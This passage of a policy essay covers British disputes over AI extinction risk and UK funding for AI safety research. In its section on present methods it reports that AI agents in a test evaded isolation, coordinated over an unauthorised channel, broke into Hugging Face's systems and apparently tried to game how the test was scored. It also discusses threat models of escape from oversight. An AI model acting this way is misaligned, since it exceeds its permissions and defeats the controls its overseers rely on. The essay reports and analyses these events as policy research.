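The two texts are less opposed than they look. The Center for AI Safety's statement gave no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly sign it. BCS began by flatly denying the threat, but it said a good outcome depended on good decisions, and it asked for a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation", which many people who feared extinction also wanted.

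They would have disagreed about what to regulate. BCS wanted rules for the use of AI rather than for the technology itself. For a hospital chatbot, regulators would inspect the hospital's service but not the underlying language model, which is what a frontier-safety team most wants to test. BCS also thought that licensed professionals should create and manage AI. This is a reasonable idea, though BCS, as a professional body, could be expected to favour it.

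### How many people agreed with them

Journalists gave both lists a lot of weight. The BBC put the number of BCS signatures in its headline, *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*. Rashik Parmar, BCS's chief executive, claimed the letter showed that the technology community did not believe in "evil robot overlords".

The BCS letter could not show how widely its view was shared. BCS had around 70,000 members, so even if every signatory belonged to it, only about 2 per cent of the membership had signed. The Center for AI Safety had just over 350 signatures when it published its statement. Both organisations collected the names of people who agreed with them and had no means of counting everyone else. Someone who did not respond to the BCS invitation might have feared extinction, thought the question silly, or been away.

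"Experts" also covered a wide range of people. The names BCS published lean towards people who manage, test and audit computer systems, including a civil servant at the Department for Work and Pensions and the head of digital transformation at NHS Kent and Medway. They would know a lot about how software fails once an organisation depends on it. The Center's list includes the musician Grimes, but it has far more people who build or study large models than the BCS list does. Those people understand the technology better, but some probably chose the field because they already believed it would become extremely powerful.

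Kasirzadeh, Aitken, Taddeo and Forshaw were four of the Turing's roughly 500 affiliated researchers, or less than 1 per cent. Three of the four were sceptics, but they are too small a group to show how common that view was across the institute.

The division at Oxford roughly followed departments. Mittelstadt, Wachter, Floridi and Taddeo all worked at the Internet Institute, which studies what digital technology does to society. The Oxford academics who signed the Center's statement came mostly from engineering, computing and philosophy. The numbers are small, and job titles did not always predict people's views, since Kasirzadeh, an AI ethicist, signed the extinction statement. But the pattern resembles the difference between responsible AI and frontier safety, in that academics tended to worry about the kind of harm they were trained to study.

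A letter also combines opinions that people can hold separately. A computer scientist might think extinction very unlikely, want the government to pay for research on it anyway, and be irritated by how often it is in the newspapers. Neither BCS nor the Center for AI Safety offered a statement that matched those views. Finding out what British researchers believed would require a random survey with separate questions about the likelihood of extinction, the priority it deserves and the publicity it gets. The arguments made by the most outspoken people in 2023 are useful, but they are almost no help in estimating how many colleagues agreed.

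### From Oxford's press office to Downing Street

The University of Oxford publicised both camps. A year after the extinction statement, it promoted a paper in Science, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, and offered journalists interviews with Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, two of its Oxford authors (University of Oxford, 2024). The university's website had earlier carried Mittelstadt and Wachter's essay about science fiction. The university evidently let its academics disagree in public and did not treat extreme risk as an embarrassing subject.

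In February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of AI who also directed the Turing's work on the foundations of AI, described a disaster short of extinction. He compared AI to the Hindenburg, the airship that caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people and ending the world's interest in airships. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported his remarks to The Guardian in *„Moment Hindenburga”. Znany naukowiec ostrzega przed wyścigiem AI*. Wooldridge thought companies were under unbearable commercial pressure to release tools before testing them properly. He described three scenarios that he considered very plausible: a faulty software update in self-driving cars, an AI-assisted cyberattack that grounded the world's airlines, and the collapse of a large company because its AI did something stupid. Anyone who took these scenarios seriously would want much stricter testing.

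That September, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, made extinction front-page news. Coxon posted that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. When the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate on 9 September, he called it "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

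British academics and officials responded differently over the next three months. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) argued on 21 September that the world urgently needed better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. This was consistent with the 2023 statement, which Osborne had signed. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, also at Oxford, were calmer. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, they cited their colleague Ciaran Martin's view that fears of an AI "cyber-Armageddon are overdone", although they thought that the way AI agents had begun to coordinate raised new and radical uncertainties.

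George Williamson, the Turing's new chief executive, gave an interview to The Guardian on 10 October, mostly about why Britain needed AI of its own. Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reported for The Next Web that he also doubted claims about AI wiping out humanity and had not seen convincing evidence for the percentages that some people in the industry quoted. This comes closer to an institutional view than a fellow's signature on a letter, because Williamson was speaking as chief executive. However, there is no sign that he wanted anyone to stop studying the claims.

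Ten days later, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *AI's existential crisis* that when companies warn that their own technology threatens humanity's existence, the public that funds and fuels it should demand more than promises of economic growth. They had asked people in 2023 to look away from the warnings, but now they were using them as a reason to demand more from the companies, which makes sense whether or not the warnings are true.

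On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read part of a letter from AISI to a committee of MPs. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham planned to make control of AI the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. He wanted its members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

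Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, seemed to go further later that week. Times Radio asked whether he agreed with an expert who was losing sleep over the possibility of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He then quickly turned to another worry, that Britain would depend on foreign companies because it had not built the technology itself.

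Two months earlier Narayan had been much more sceptical. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reported that he took Coxon's warning seriously but was "much more focused on risks today", such as cyberattacks and biochemical weapons. He called the "logical loops" needed to turn these into an existential question "quite significant and severe". AISI's letter may have changed his mind, but it is at least as likely that, as a minister on live radio in the week of the prime minister's warning, he did not want to sound unconcerned.

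By December 2026, Williamson, the head of the national institute for AI, was publicly doubtful about extinction, while the government was publicly alarmed about losing control of AI. These positions did not quite conflict, because Williamson was talking about percentages and AISI had not given one.

### What ten per cent means

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from past cases, as an insurer does when it uses the records of millions of young drivers to estimate how likely one is to crash. Extinction has not happened, and no one would be left afterwards to correct the estimate. When Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 per cent, he was stating how strongly he believed it would happen after weighing the arguments.

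Such numbers can still be useful. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days earns some trust if it rains on about a hundred of them. But nobody can build such a record on extinction, and a good record on rain or elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives Hinton's own estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. He knows far more about neural networks than almost anyone, which helps him judge what they might learn to do, but helps him less in judging how armies, governments and the public would react.

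Williamson was therefore right to be unimpressed by the percentages. But the lack of good evidence for a 10 per cent risk does not show that the risk is zero, and governments often have to act without knowing the odds.

How much the estimated risk of extinction matters depends on how much it costs to reduce it. If the government will pay £2 million to save one life, it should pay up to £140 trillion to prevent the deaths of all 70 million people in Britain. AISI costs roughly £60 million a year, so it would be worth the money if it reduced the yearly chance of extinction by more than about one in 2.3 million. Whether the true risk is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent would hardly affect the decision.

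Suppose ministers are considering a slowdown in AI that would cost Britain £30 billion a year, about 1 per cent of national income. To be worthwhile on the same basis, it would have to reduce the yearly risk by about one in 4,700, which is 500 times as much. Someone who thinks the total risk is one in a million should reject the slowdown, while someone who agrees with Hubinger should probably accept it. People who want to slow AI down therefore need much better evidence than people who want a testing laboratory.

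Sceptics reasonably object that the sum at stake in this sort of calculation is so large that it would justify funding almost any scheme whose promoters claimed to be preventing the end of the world. The calculation also assumes that AISI reduces the risk at all, which nobody has measured. It shows that the exact percentage matters little when a precaution is cheap, but it cannot show that a particular precaution works.

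AISI's letter is more persuasive than the percentages because it concerns things that people can investigate. Researchers can find out whether AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and whether a safety technique that works on one model still works on a stronger one. AISI reported that it had no reliable evidence that safety techniques carry over in this way, and Williamson had no convincing evidence for the percentages. They can both be right. Cautious and relaxed people disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. A company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, even if nobody has shown that it is deadly. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, developers would have to show that their models were safe, however weak the extinction estimates were.

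Osborne and Barez's call for better measurement is the natural response to this problem. Sceptics should welcome it too, since it would be odd to complain that a risk lacks evidence and then oppose funding to collect it.

### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

In comments published by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' opinions, Aitken called the idea that AI might surpass and threaten humanity "unrealistic" and said it was diverting attention from real risks. Jecker (2024), a bioethicist at the University of Washington, made a similar argument about diverted attention in the Journal of Medical Ethics.

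The claim that extinction risk is a distraction depends heavily on the claim that it is unrealistic. If a surveyor tells a hospital that its roof may collapse, the managers can reasonably complain that she is distracting them from infection control only if the roof is sound. They would then need to explain why it is sound, and calling her warning a distraction does not do that. The two camps made so little progress with each other because one was discussing how to divide attention between two problems, while the other thought only one of the problems was real.

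A more modest version of the argument survives this objection. Even if the danger is real, politicians and newspapers might give it too much of their time, because a story about the end of the world attracts attention more easily than one about a biased benefits system. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, did not ask anybody to choose between the two concerns. It wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was "crucial" to address the harms people were already experiencing. But ministers still have limited time to divide between them.

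Events in Britain give a rough indication of what concern about extinction crowded out. The clearest case was the taskforce, which ministers first meant to promote the adoption of AI and then turned towards safety, but adoption was not the work that Aitken wanted to protect.

The government still planned work on present harms, including tests of societal impacts at AISI and a roadmap for AI assurance. The Turing cut projects in 2025 because it was shifting to defence and national security, as Peter Kyle had asked. Researchers who lost a project on health or inequality therefore had more reason to blame Kyle than Nick Bostrom.

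Politicians' attention is a separate question, as Stephanie Hare's complaint about the Bletchley Park guest list suggests. Responsible AI might well have received more money and ministerial time if nobody had mentioned extinction. But fear of extinction may also have made ministers more interested in AI risks of every kind. Budgets alone are not enough to tell which is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Hinton had not spoken out.

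Narayan's interviews are a small piece of evidence against the idea that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. When a journalist asked him about extinction in September, he talked about cyberattacks. When another asked in December, he talked about dependence on foreign technology.

### Who gains from the warnings

Aitken also observed that claims about superintelligence increasingly came from large technology companies, mostly in Silicon Valley. She suspected that the claims were meant to draw attention away from the decisions of the people running those companies. Prospect's essay developed the argument in 2026. On this view, the industry has spent years setting the terms of debate and promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. Warnings about AI's dangers can then flatter its makers by implying that they are geniuses.

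A company could also profit from such warnings in more practical ways. Investors may pay more for its shares if they think its technology is powerful enough to be frightening. If the warnings lead to strict licensing, a rich company can afford it more easily than a start-up or the open-source developers whom Martin Goodson wanted to support. Talk about the fate of humanity may also draw attention away from lawsuits over copyright.

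The theory explains some of the warnings better than others. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement, which fits the theory, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, although Meta also had investors to impress. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which would be an unusual way to promote them. Rees and Torr, who signed the same statement as the chief executives, were university professors.

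The motive behind a warning cannot show whether the warning is true. If a drug company announces that its best-selling pill may cause heart attacks, a doctor might suspect that it has a newer pill to sell, but she would still examine her patients' hearts. Suspicion is a good reason to disregard a company's word and look for independent evidence. The British government set up AISI partly because outsiders could not verify AI companies' own safety tests.

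Critics can reply that AISI has an interest too, since its budget depends on ministers continuing to think that AI is dangerous. That is true, but nearly everyone else in the argument also has something to gain. BCS would benefit if governments required AI professionals to hold licences. Ethicists who study present harms compete for grants with people who study future ones. Williamson leads an institute that wants money to build British models, and the Treasury would be harder to persuade if it thought AI might cause human extinction. Because this objection discredits all sides equally, it does not help anyone decide between them. It is better to prefer claims that others can check, which favours AISI's observations about safety techniques over anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

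Mittelstadt and Wachter's October 2026 essay suggests a more productive use for the suspicion. The public is entitled to know whether executives sincerely believe that their products could end civilisation and, if they do, to ask for a lot in return for tolerating those products.

### Whether present methods can get there

A sceptic can ignore motives and percentages and argue that today's AI will never become capable enough to be an existential danger. Some of Wooldridge's remarks support this view, although he himself concluded that companies should be more careful. He pointed out that predicting the next word makes a language model "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and very poor at others. It fails unpredictably, cannot detect its own errors, and sounds confident even when it is wrong. It is hard to picture such a machine carrying out a long, complicated plan against an intelligent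 enemy.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also points to physical obstacles. A superintelligent system would exist in a world where factories, power stations and supply chains need maintenance, and it would have to overcome many limits before it could "go rogue". People would have several chances to notice and intervene. They could also reduce the danger by dealing with ordinary problems, without making extinction a global priority.

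This case has held up better on physical limits than on planning. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. METR, the American non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

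That is a petty reason to attack a company, but the attack involved sustained work, coordination and a breach of the limits that people had set, all by systems of the kind that predict one word after another. An attacker can fail 99 times and still succeed on the hundredth, so the agents did not need to be as reliable as a bank's software.

Burnham also told the MPs that AI tools had helped someone carry out a cyberattack that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not explain how officials had counted the attacks, and using AI to attack a ministry is misuse rather than loss of control. Such attacks do, however, make it harder to argue that AI systems are too weak to matter.

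Progress in AI research is more important to the argument than any single attack. In its letter, AISI described an accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models. It judged that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, had "come a lot closer in recent months", but did not claim that it had already happened. If it does happen, the limits of present methods will be a poor guide to what AI can do, since AI could be searching for new methods.

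Other claims from that autumn deserve more caution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude chatbot. Nobody had verified the proof when Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, announced that "superintelligence is arriving". Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so Alpöge's claim will eventually become evidence for one side or the other, but Wang was making a prediction about a technology his own company was trying to build.

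Ravetz and colleagues gave a reason to worry about controlling AI that does not depend on superintelligence. They compared AI to goats that people brought to islands. The goats went wild and destroyed the vegetation, though they were no cleverer than the islanders. Ravetz and colleagues argued that once a system has become deeply uncertain, trying to control it can make it more dangerous, although people who recognise the problem early may still be able to change its course. On this account, the jaggedness Wooldridge described is not reassuring, because an unreliable machine can still be widely used and difficult to get rid of.

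It is still a long way from a wrecked island to an extinct species, and here Narayan's "logical loops" are worth writing out. For AI to kill everyone through its own actions, roughly five things have to happen:

1. Developers build a system far more capable than today's.
2. The system pursues something incompatible with people's survival.
3. It escapes their oversight.
4. It acquires the means to kill on an enormous scale.
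5. People fail to stop it in time.

If each step has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the total risk is about 3 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the total is about 0.03 per cent, a hundred times smaller. To reach Hubinger's 10 per cent, each step needs a chance of about 63 per cent. Two well-informed people who differ moderately about every step can therefore reach totals so far apart that each thinks the other is being absurd.

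The events of 2026 should make a fair-minded sceptic less doubtful about some of these steps. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could pursue an aim their developers had not given them and evade the controls meant to contain them, at least for a few days and for a trivial purpose. AISI's judgement about self-improvement makes a far more capable system easier to imagine. But nothing Burnham described to the committee involved an AI system acquiring the means to kill millions of people, or people losing the ability to shut one down. Sceptics who told the public in 2023 that the whole idea was false claimed more than they knew. Narayan's September answer, that the risks were growing and that the last few steps to extinction were still very large, would have been easier to defend.

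## What the research councils funded as safe, trusted and responsible AI

British academics, including those who signed rival letters in 2023, often rely on research councils to fund their work. Between 2019 and 2023 the councils announced four large programmes on safe, trustworthy or responsible AI, worth about £84 million in public money. None was designed around frontier AI. Funding for that came only after AISI began making its own grants, with UKRI as a partner.

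### Driverless cars and the memory of GM crops

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme began in 2020 with £33 million. Academics proposed it through EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative, and EPSRC ran it for UKRI. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* describes an autonomous system as anything from a software algorithm to a robot, provided it can make independent decisions, learn and change its behaviour. That description would cover a language-model agent, but the main examples in the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) are driverless cars and robots.

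Southampton's coordinating hub was to receive £11.7 million and seven research groups, known as nodes, £3 million each, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022). York led the node on resilience and Leicester the one on verifiability, meaning whether anyone can prove that a system does what it should. Heriot-Watt led the node on trust, which aimed to find out how to build trust in a machine and restore that trust after a failure, in order to increase adoption (Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes*). EPSRC (2021) also offered up to £3 million for as many as four projects on responsibility.

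The interest in adoption came partly from earlier disappointments with other technologies. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page by Horizon, a digital research institute at Nottingham, begins with genetically modified crops and fracking, whose industries suffered from public opposition. The organisers feared that people would reject useful machines, while frontier-safety researchers fear nearly the opposite, that people will rely on systems that do not deserve their trust. UKRI also wanted the machines to be reliable, and making driverless cars brake for pedestrians is a good aim for a safety programme.

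The programme's timing also excuses a lot. Universities were already advertising the call for nodes in December 2019, six months before GPT-3.

### Courts, clinics and harm audits

Responsible AI UK is harder to excuse, because UKRI announced the £31 million consortium in June 2023, the month Hogarth took over the taskforce. Southampton again led it. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* described the aim as an "ecosystem for responsible and trustworthy AI" that would respond to society's needs. The consortium would fund research into what responsible AI is, how to build it into existing systems, and how it affects people.

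The councils had settled the subject before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), a notice for its physicists, listed the call on 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, with a deadline of 11 January. The winners could still adapt their plans, and in 2024 they chose three "keystone" projects, which received about £3.5 million each:

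- Northumbria University led a study of uncertainty in AI tools for police and courts. Marion Oswald, its leader, worried that one part of the justice system would feed information into a tool and another part would act on the result without understanding its limits. She thought a miscarriage of justice was "only a matter of time".
- Queen Mary University of London led work on the limitations of language models in medicine and law. British judges could already use such models to summarise cases.
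- The University of Glasgow led the development of tools to let people with no background in AI audit systems for bias and invented information.

UKRI added £4 million, some of it for satellite projects, according to its *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. The Turing, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Digital Good Network shared £750,000 to bring public opinion into AI research and policy.

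The Queen Mary project shows that the councils were aware of language models, but its researchers studied whether a doctor or a judge could rely on the models, not what a criminal could do with them. King's College London, a partner in the Glasgow project, described the project's purpose as making AI "safer" in the title of *King's part of major project to empower regulators and end users*. It then explained that the tools would help create fairer outcomes, which is not how a frontier-safety researcher would have used the word "safer".

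Gopal Ramchurn, who headed Responsible AI UK, thought engineers took too narrow a view of the subject. He told The Engineer, in *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI*, that an AI system could pass its tests in well-defined settings without earning the trust of the public, government or industry. He was right that testing is not enough, but for frontier AI the more urgent problem was that hardly any good tests existed.

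### Proofs at King's, assurance at York

The councils also pay for doctoral training centres, where students start in yearly groups and train together. King's College London and Imperial College London opened one in Safe and Trusted AI in September 2019 and planned to take about 65 students over five years. UKRI was spending £100 million on 16 such centres, an average of £6.25 million each.

*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), the college's announcement, defines a safe system as one for which "some assurance can be provided about system behaviour". The students were to get that assurance from symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules in a form people can read. For example, a warehouse robot might have a rule against entering an aisle with a person in it. A researcher can write the robot's possible moves as logic and have a computer check whether any permitted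 sequence breaks the rule. If none does, the researcher has a proof that the rule holds, which is much stronger evidence than a thousand successful tests. The proof applies only if the written model matches the real warehouse, so it won't protect a worker the robot's camera fails to detect.

Nobody can do this for a whole large language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than written rules. King's and Imperial therefore chose the branch of AI where safety was easiest to prove, just as the industry was moving to one where it was hardest. The choice was scientifically respectable, and the two universities had some of the world's leading experts in that branch. The centre's *PhD programme* page still described symbolic AI as its focus in September 2026.

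Not all students stayed within those limits. Wenxi Wu worked on safe motion planning for robots, but Shahin Honarvar tested language models that write code. The centre reported that Richard Willis had arranged to move to an AISI-funded project on how groups of AI agents cooperate. His move is a small example of a council-funded student becoming useful to frontier safety, although the council had not planned it.

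York's doctoral training centre came closer to the subject. UKRI announced it in October 2023, on the eve of the Bletchley Park summit, as one of 12 centres sharing £117 million, an average of £9.75 million each. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* calls it the country's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme "focused solely" on AI safety. The centre studies the "lifelong safety assurance" of increasingly autonomous systems, which requires engineers to keep producing evidence that a system is safe as it and its surroundings change. The university planned 60 research projects, drawing on law, philosophy and sociology as well as computing.

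One of York's partners is NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, which needs approval for its systems and continual checks on them afterwards. In *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, the company welcomed the centre's emphasis on assurance for that reason. Aviation has a long record of learning from failure, and people who test frontier AI could borrow a good deal from it. But aviation engineers usually know what a system is for, while developers of a general-purpose model do not know everything it can do, and finding out is a large part of the work.

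King's had bid in the same round for a centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible" AI. The bid was on the shortlist in UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023) but was not among the 12 winners. King's now runs its own doctoral programme under the same name.

### How a council chooses

A council usually starts by publishing a call for proposals, which sets the subject, the budget and who may apply. Academics submit proposals, other academics review them, and a panel ranks those that pass review. The council normally pays 80 per cent of a project's cost, so the university has to cover £200,000 of a £1 million project.

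In 2023, a lecturer who wanted to set up a doctoral centre to study whether language models hide dangerous abilities during tests would first have needed a funding call that covered the subject. UKRI also asked for at least 50 students and around 20 to 40 supervisors with a proven record of supervising doctorates. She would have struggled to find 20 qualified colleagues, while a professor of robotics would have had a much easier time. More than a dozen academics at British universities signed the extinction statement that spring, but they included philosophers and an astronomer, and signing it did not make them experts in testing language models.

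Anyone proposing a centre would also have wanted partners. The first 16 centres attracted £78 million from outside organisations and £23 million from universities on top of UKRI's £100 million, according to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*. The 12 centres of 2023 attracted another £110 million in cash, equipment and expertise. NATS has an obvious reason to support research on air traffic control, but the organisations with most reason to support research on misaligned models were AI companies, whose own products needed testing, and a few foundations.

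The rules are evidence that an established field had an advantage. The claim that the councils would have turned the lecturer down is only an inference, because there seems to be no public example of them rejecting a frontier-safety bid. Reviewers may have been suspicious of a subject with few journals and no senior professors, but nobody has shown that they were. The King's bid also failed, although it came from an established field. The councils may simply have received very few proposals on frontier AI, either because few academics wanted to do the work or because academics read the calls and decided not to apply.

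Academics could use the Big Ideas initiative to propose a whole programme, and they chose autonomous systems, which counts slightly against the councils' critics. But a scheme that depends on what many academics want will tend to favour subjects many of them already study.

### AISI starts giving money away

The first grants from the AI Safety Institute (AISI) were a compromise between its interests and the councils'. It announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argued that AI's risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. This brought the scheme close to responsible AI, except that AISI wanted researchers to prepare for models more advanced than those already in use.

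EPSRC and Innovate UK, UKRI's agency for business innovation, managed the review of more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, a panel judged those, and AISI made the final choice. *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 winners, each awarded up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total. AISI planned larger awards in later rounds. Granted AI, a grant-listing site, puts the whole fund at £8.5 million, but it is a weak source for that figure.

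Judging by their titles, about five of the 20 projects are on how AI agents behave or make decisions. For example, Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford studied the safety of agents that operate a computer. Torr had signed the extinction statement. Most of the other projects, such as Gina Neff's at Queen Mary on workers and AI risk, would have suited Responsible AI UK. The Turing won a grant to study AI-generated disinformation during security incidents.

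The Alignment Project, which AISI launched on 30 July 2025, was a much clearer break, because no council programme had put loss of control at the centre of a call like this. Alignment research is about making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asked applicants to work on either of two problems: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try.

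The fund started with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 7 per cent of applications succeeded, much the same rate as for the systemic grants, and funding averaged £450,000 a project.

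AISI picked out three of the winners as examples:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system with two parts, one of which proposes hypotheses while the other checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems. They also want to know what happens when a developer makes a system forget things.
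- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable, so that developers have a better idea of which of many possible models they will end up with.

All three are based in North America, so British academics received less than the full £27 million. The fund was never meant to subsidise British universities, and the best alignment researchers may well live elsewhere.

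AISI also chose proposals differently. According to its timetable, it would tell applicants within a week of the deadline whether they had reached the second stage. Those who had would spend four weeks improving their proposals with a member of AISI's staff. An academic with a good idea but no experience of alignment would get more help this way than from a council's anonymous reviewers. But AISI's staff could also steer applicants towards ideas the staff favoured, which independent review is supposed to prevent.

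The funders raise a similar worry, because they include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as well as OpenAI, all of which would benefit if the public thought alignment was being dealt with. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund's advisers included Bengio, whose non-profit won a grant, and Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board made the decisions, so the two men may have had no say in them. Still, a fund like this would be easier to trust if it published who assessed each proposal.

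The 800 applications are the best evidence about the lecturer's problem. Hundreds of teams offered to work on alignment once a funder explicitly asked for it. Some had probably relabelled existing work, and nobody knows how many would have applied in 2020. But by 2025, a shortage of interested researchers was no longer a good reason for a council not to fund alignment research.

In February 2026 AISI promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* that summer. By August, the project's page listed awards of over £27 million to over 60 projects, but AISI wrote there that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

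### Adding it up

The table sorts the programmes by what their organisers set out to study. The two doctoral centres count as both because their students could choose frontier topics. This is generous, since there is little evidence that many did.

| Programme | Lead | Announced | Money counted | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AISI | 2025 | £27m from all funders | Frontier AI |
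| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI, with UKRI | 2024 | £4m at most | Both |
| Safe AI Systems doctoral centre | York | 2023 | £9.75m (equal share) | Both |
| Safe and Trusted AI doctoral centre | King's, with Imperial | 2019 | £6.25m (equal share) | Both |
| Responsible AI UK | Southampton | 2023 | £35m | Deployed systems |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | Southampton | 2020 | £33m | Deployed systems |

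The total is £115 million. If half the money for mixed programmes went to frontier AI, the frontier share was £37 million, or 32 per cent. It would be 23 per cent if none of that money did and 41 per cent if all of it did.

These figures overstate the councils' own spending on frontier AI, because most of the frontier money is in the Alignment Project, and UKRI is only one of its 16 or so named funders. AISI has given a figure for OpenAI's contribution but not for UKRI's. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the frontier share falls to 29 per cent. The four programmes that the councils ran themselves cost £84 million. On the same assumption about doctoral students, only about £8 million of that (10 per cent) went to frontier AI, and the councils had not reserved any of it for the purpose.

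These sums exclude contributions from the doctoral centres' outside partners, because UKRI published only combined totals for them and some of the help was in kind. The table also excludes smaller council programmes on responsible AI, Bath's doctoral centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI, and Edinburgh's in responsible language processing. Adding them would lower the frontier share.

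Counting two public schemes outside the councils would raise the figure. AISI has a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on subjects such as misuse and human oversight of autonomous systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to back risky research, has a Safeguarded AI programme that aims to show that developers can give numerical guarantees of safety. York has also won money from that programme. Its aim is close to that of the symbolic researchers at King's, so their kind of work may matter more to frontier safety than it seemed to in 2019.

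### The £1.6 billion strategy

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, the same week ministers promoted the Alignment Project's new backers at an AI summit in India. The strategy was an obvious opportunity for the councils to say what they would do about frontier AI. UKRI backed it with £1.6 billion, its largest area of investment for 2026 to 2030.

UKRI's strategy mentions alignment once, in the foreword, where Charlotte Deane, the head of EPSRC, wrote that the duty to deploy AI safely would oblige UKRI to consider alignment, alongside malicious use, regulation and AI's effects on the environment. The strategy then sets out dozens of actions and outcomes under six headings. Environmental sustainability comes up again under four of them, but alignment does not come up again.

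Assurance gets much more attention. By 2031 UKRI wants "validated, assured systems operating in regulated sectors", with evidence that they are safe, fair and accountable. It plans to bring researchers, regulators and users together in single funding programmes, and to fund technical work on assurance, safety, explainability and reducing bias. It may also require the AI projects it funds to use particular tools and training. These measures could benefit hospitals or railways, for example. UKRI also promises to speed up assured AI for intelligence and cyber defence.

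Studying AI in regulated sectors, however, is a poor way to find the dangers of general-purpose models. A model could help someone design a pathogen long before any hospital buys it. UKRI did not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of human control or the testing of models before release. It also did not mention AISI or the Alignment Project, although it was helping to fund the project. It used the word "frontier" only when it said it hoped to attract "frontier labs" to Britain.

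UKRI also wants Britain to be a world leader in AI agents by 2031, a reasonable ambition for a country that wants an AI industry. This goal gives UKRI a particular reason to fund research on keeping agents under control, as the attack on Hugging Face showed five months later.

UKRI's strategy comes close to ignoring frontier safety, though its contribution to the Alignment Project does count as engagement with the subject. The most charitable explanation is that UKRI regarded frontier safety as AISI's job, since AISI has the access and the staff, and two public bodies need not duplicate each other's work. But UKRI never gave this explanation in the strategy, and the councils train most of the people AISI might want to hire.

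The investments named at the launch were up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million to upgrade Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer. No separate figure was given for safety, though safety researchers may use the computers, as may researchers in any field. At £400 million a year, UKRI will spend as much as the Alignment Project's entire funding, including the companies' contributions, about every 25 days.

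UKRI promised to publish a delivery plan "shortly", and the plan could still include a budget for alignment research. Until UKRI sets one, British academics who want public money for this research have to rely mainly on AISI and ARIA.

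## The 2024 review, redundancies and staff revolt

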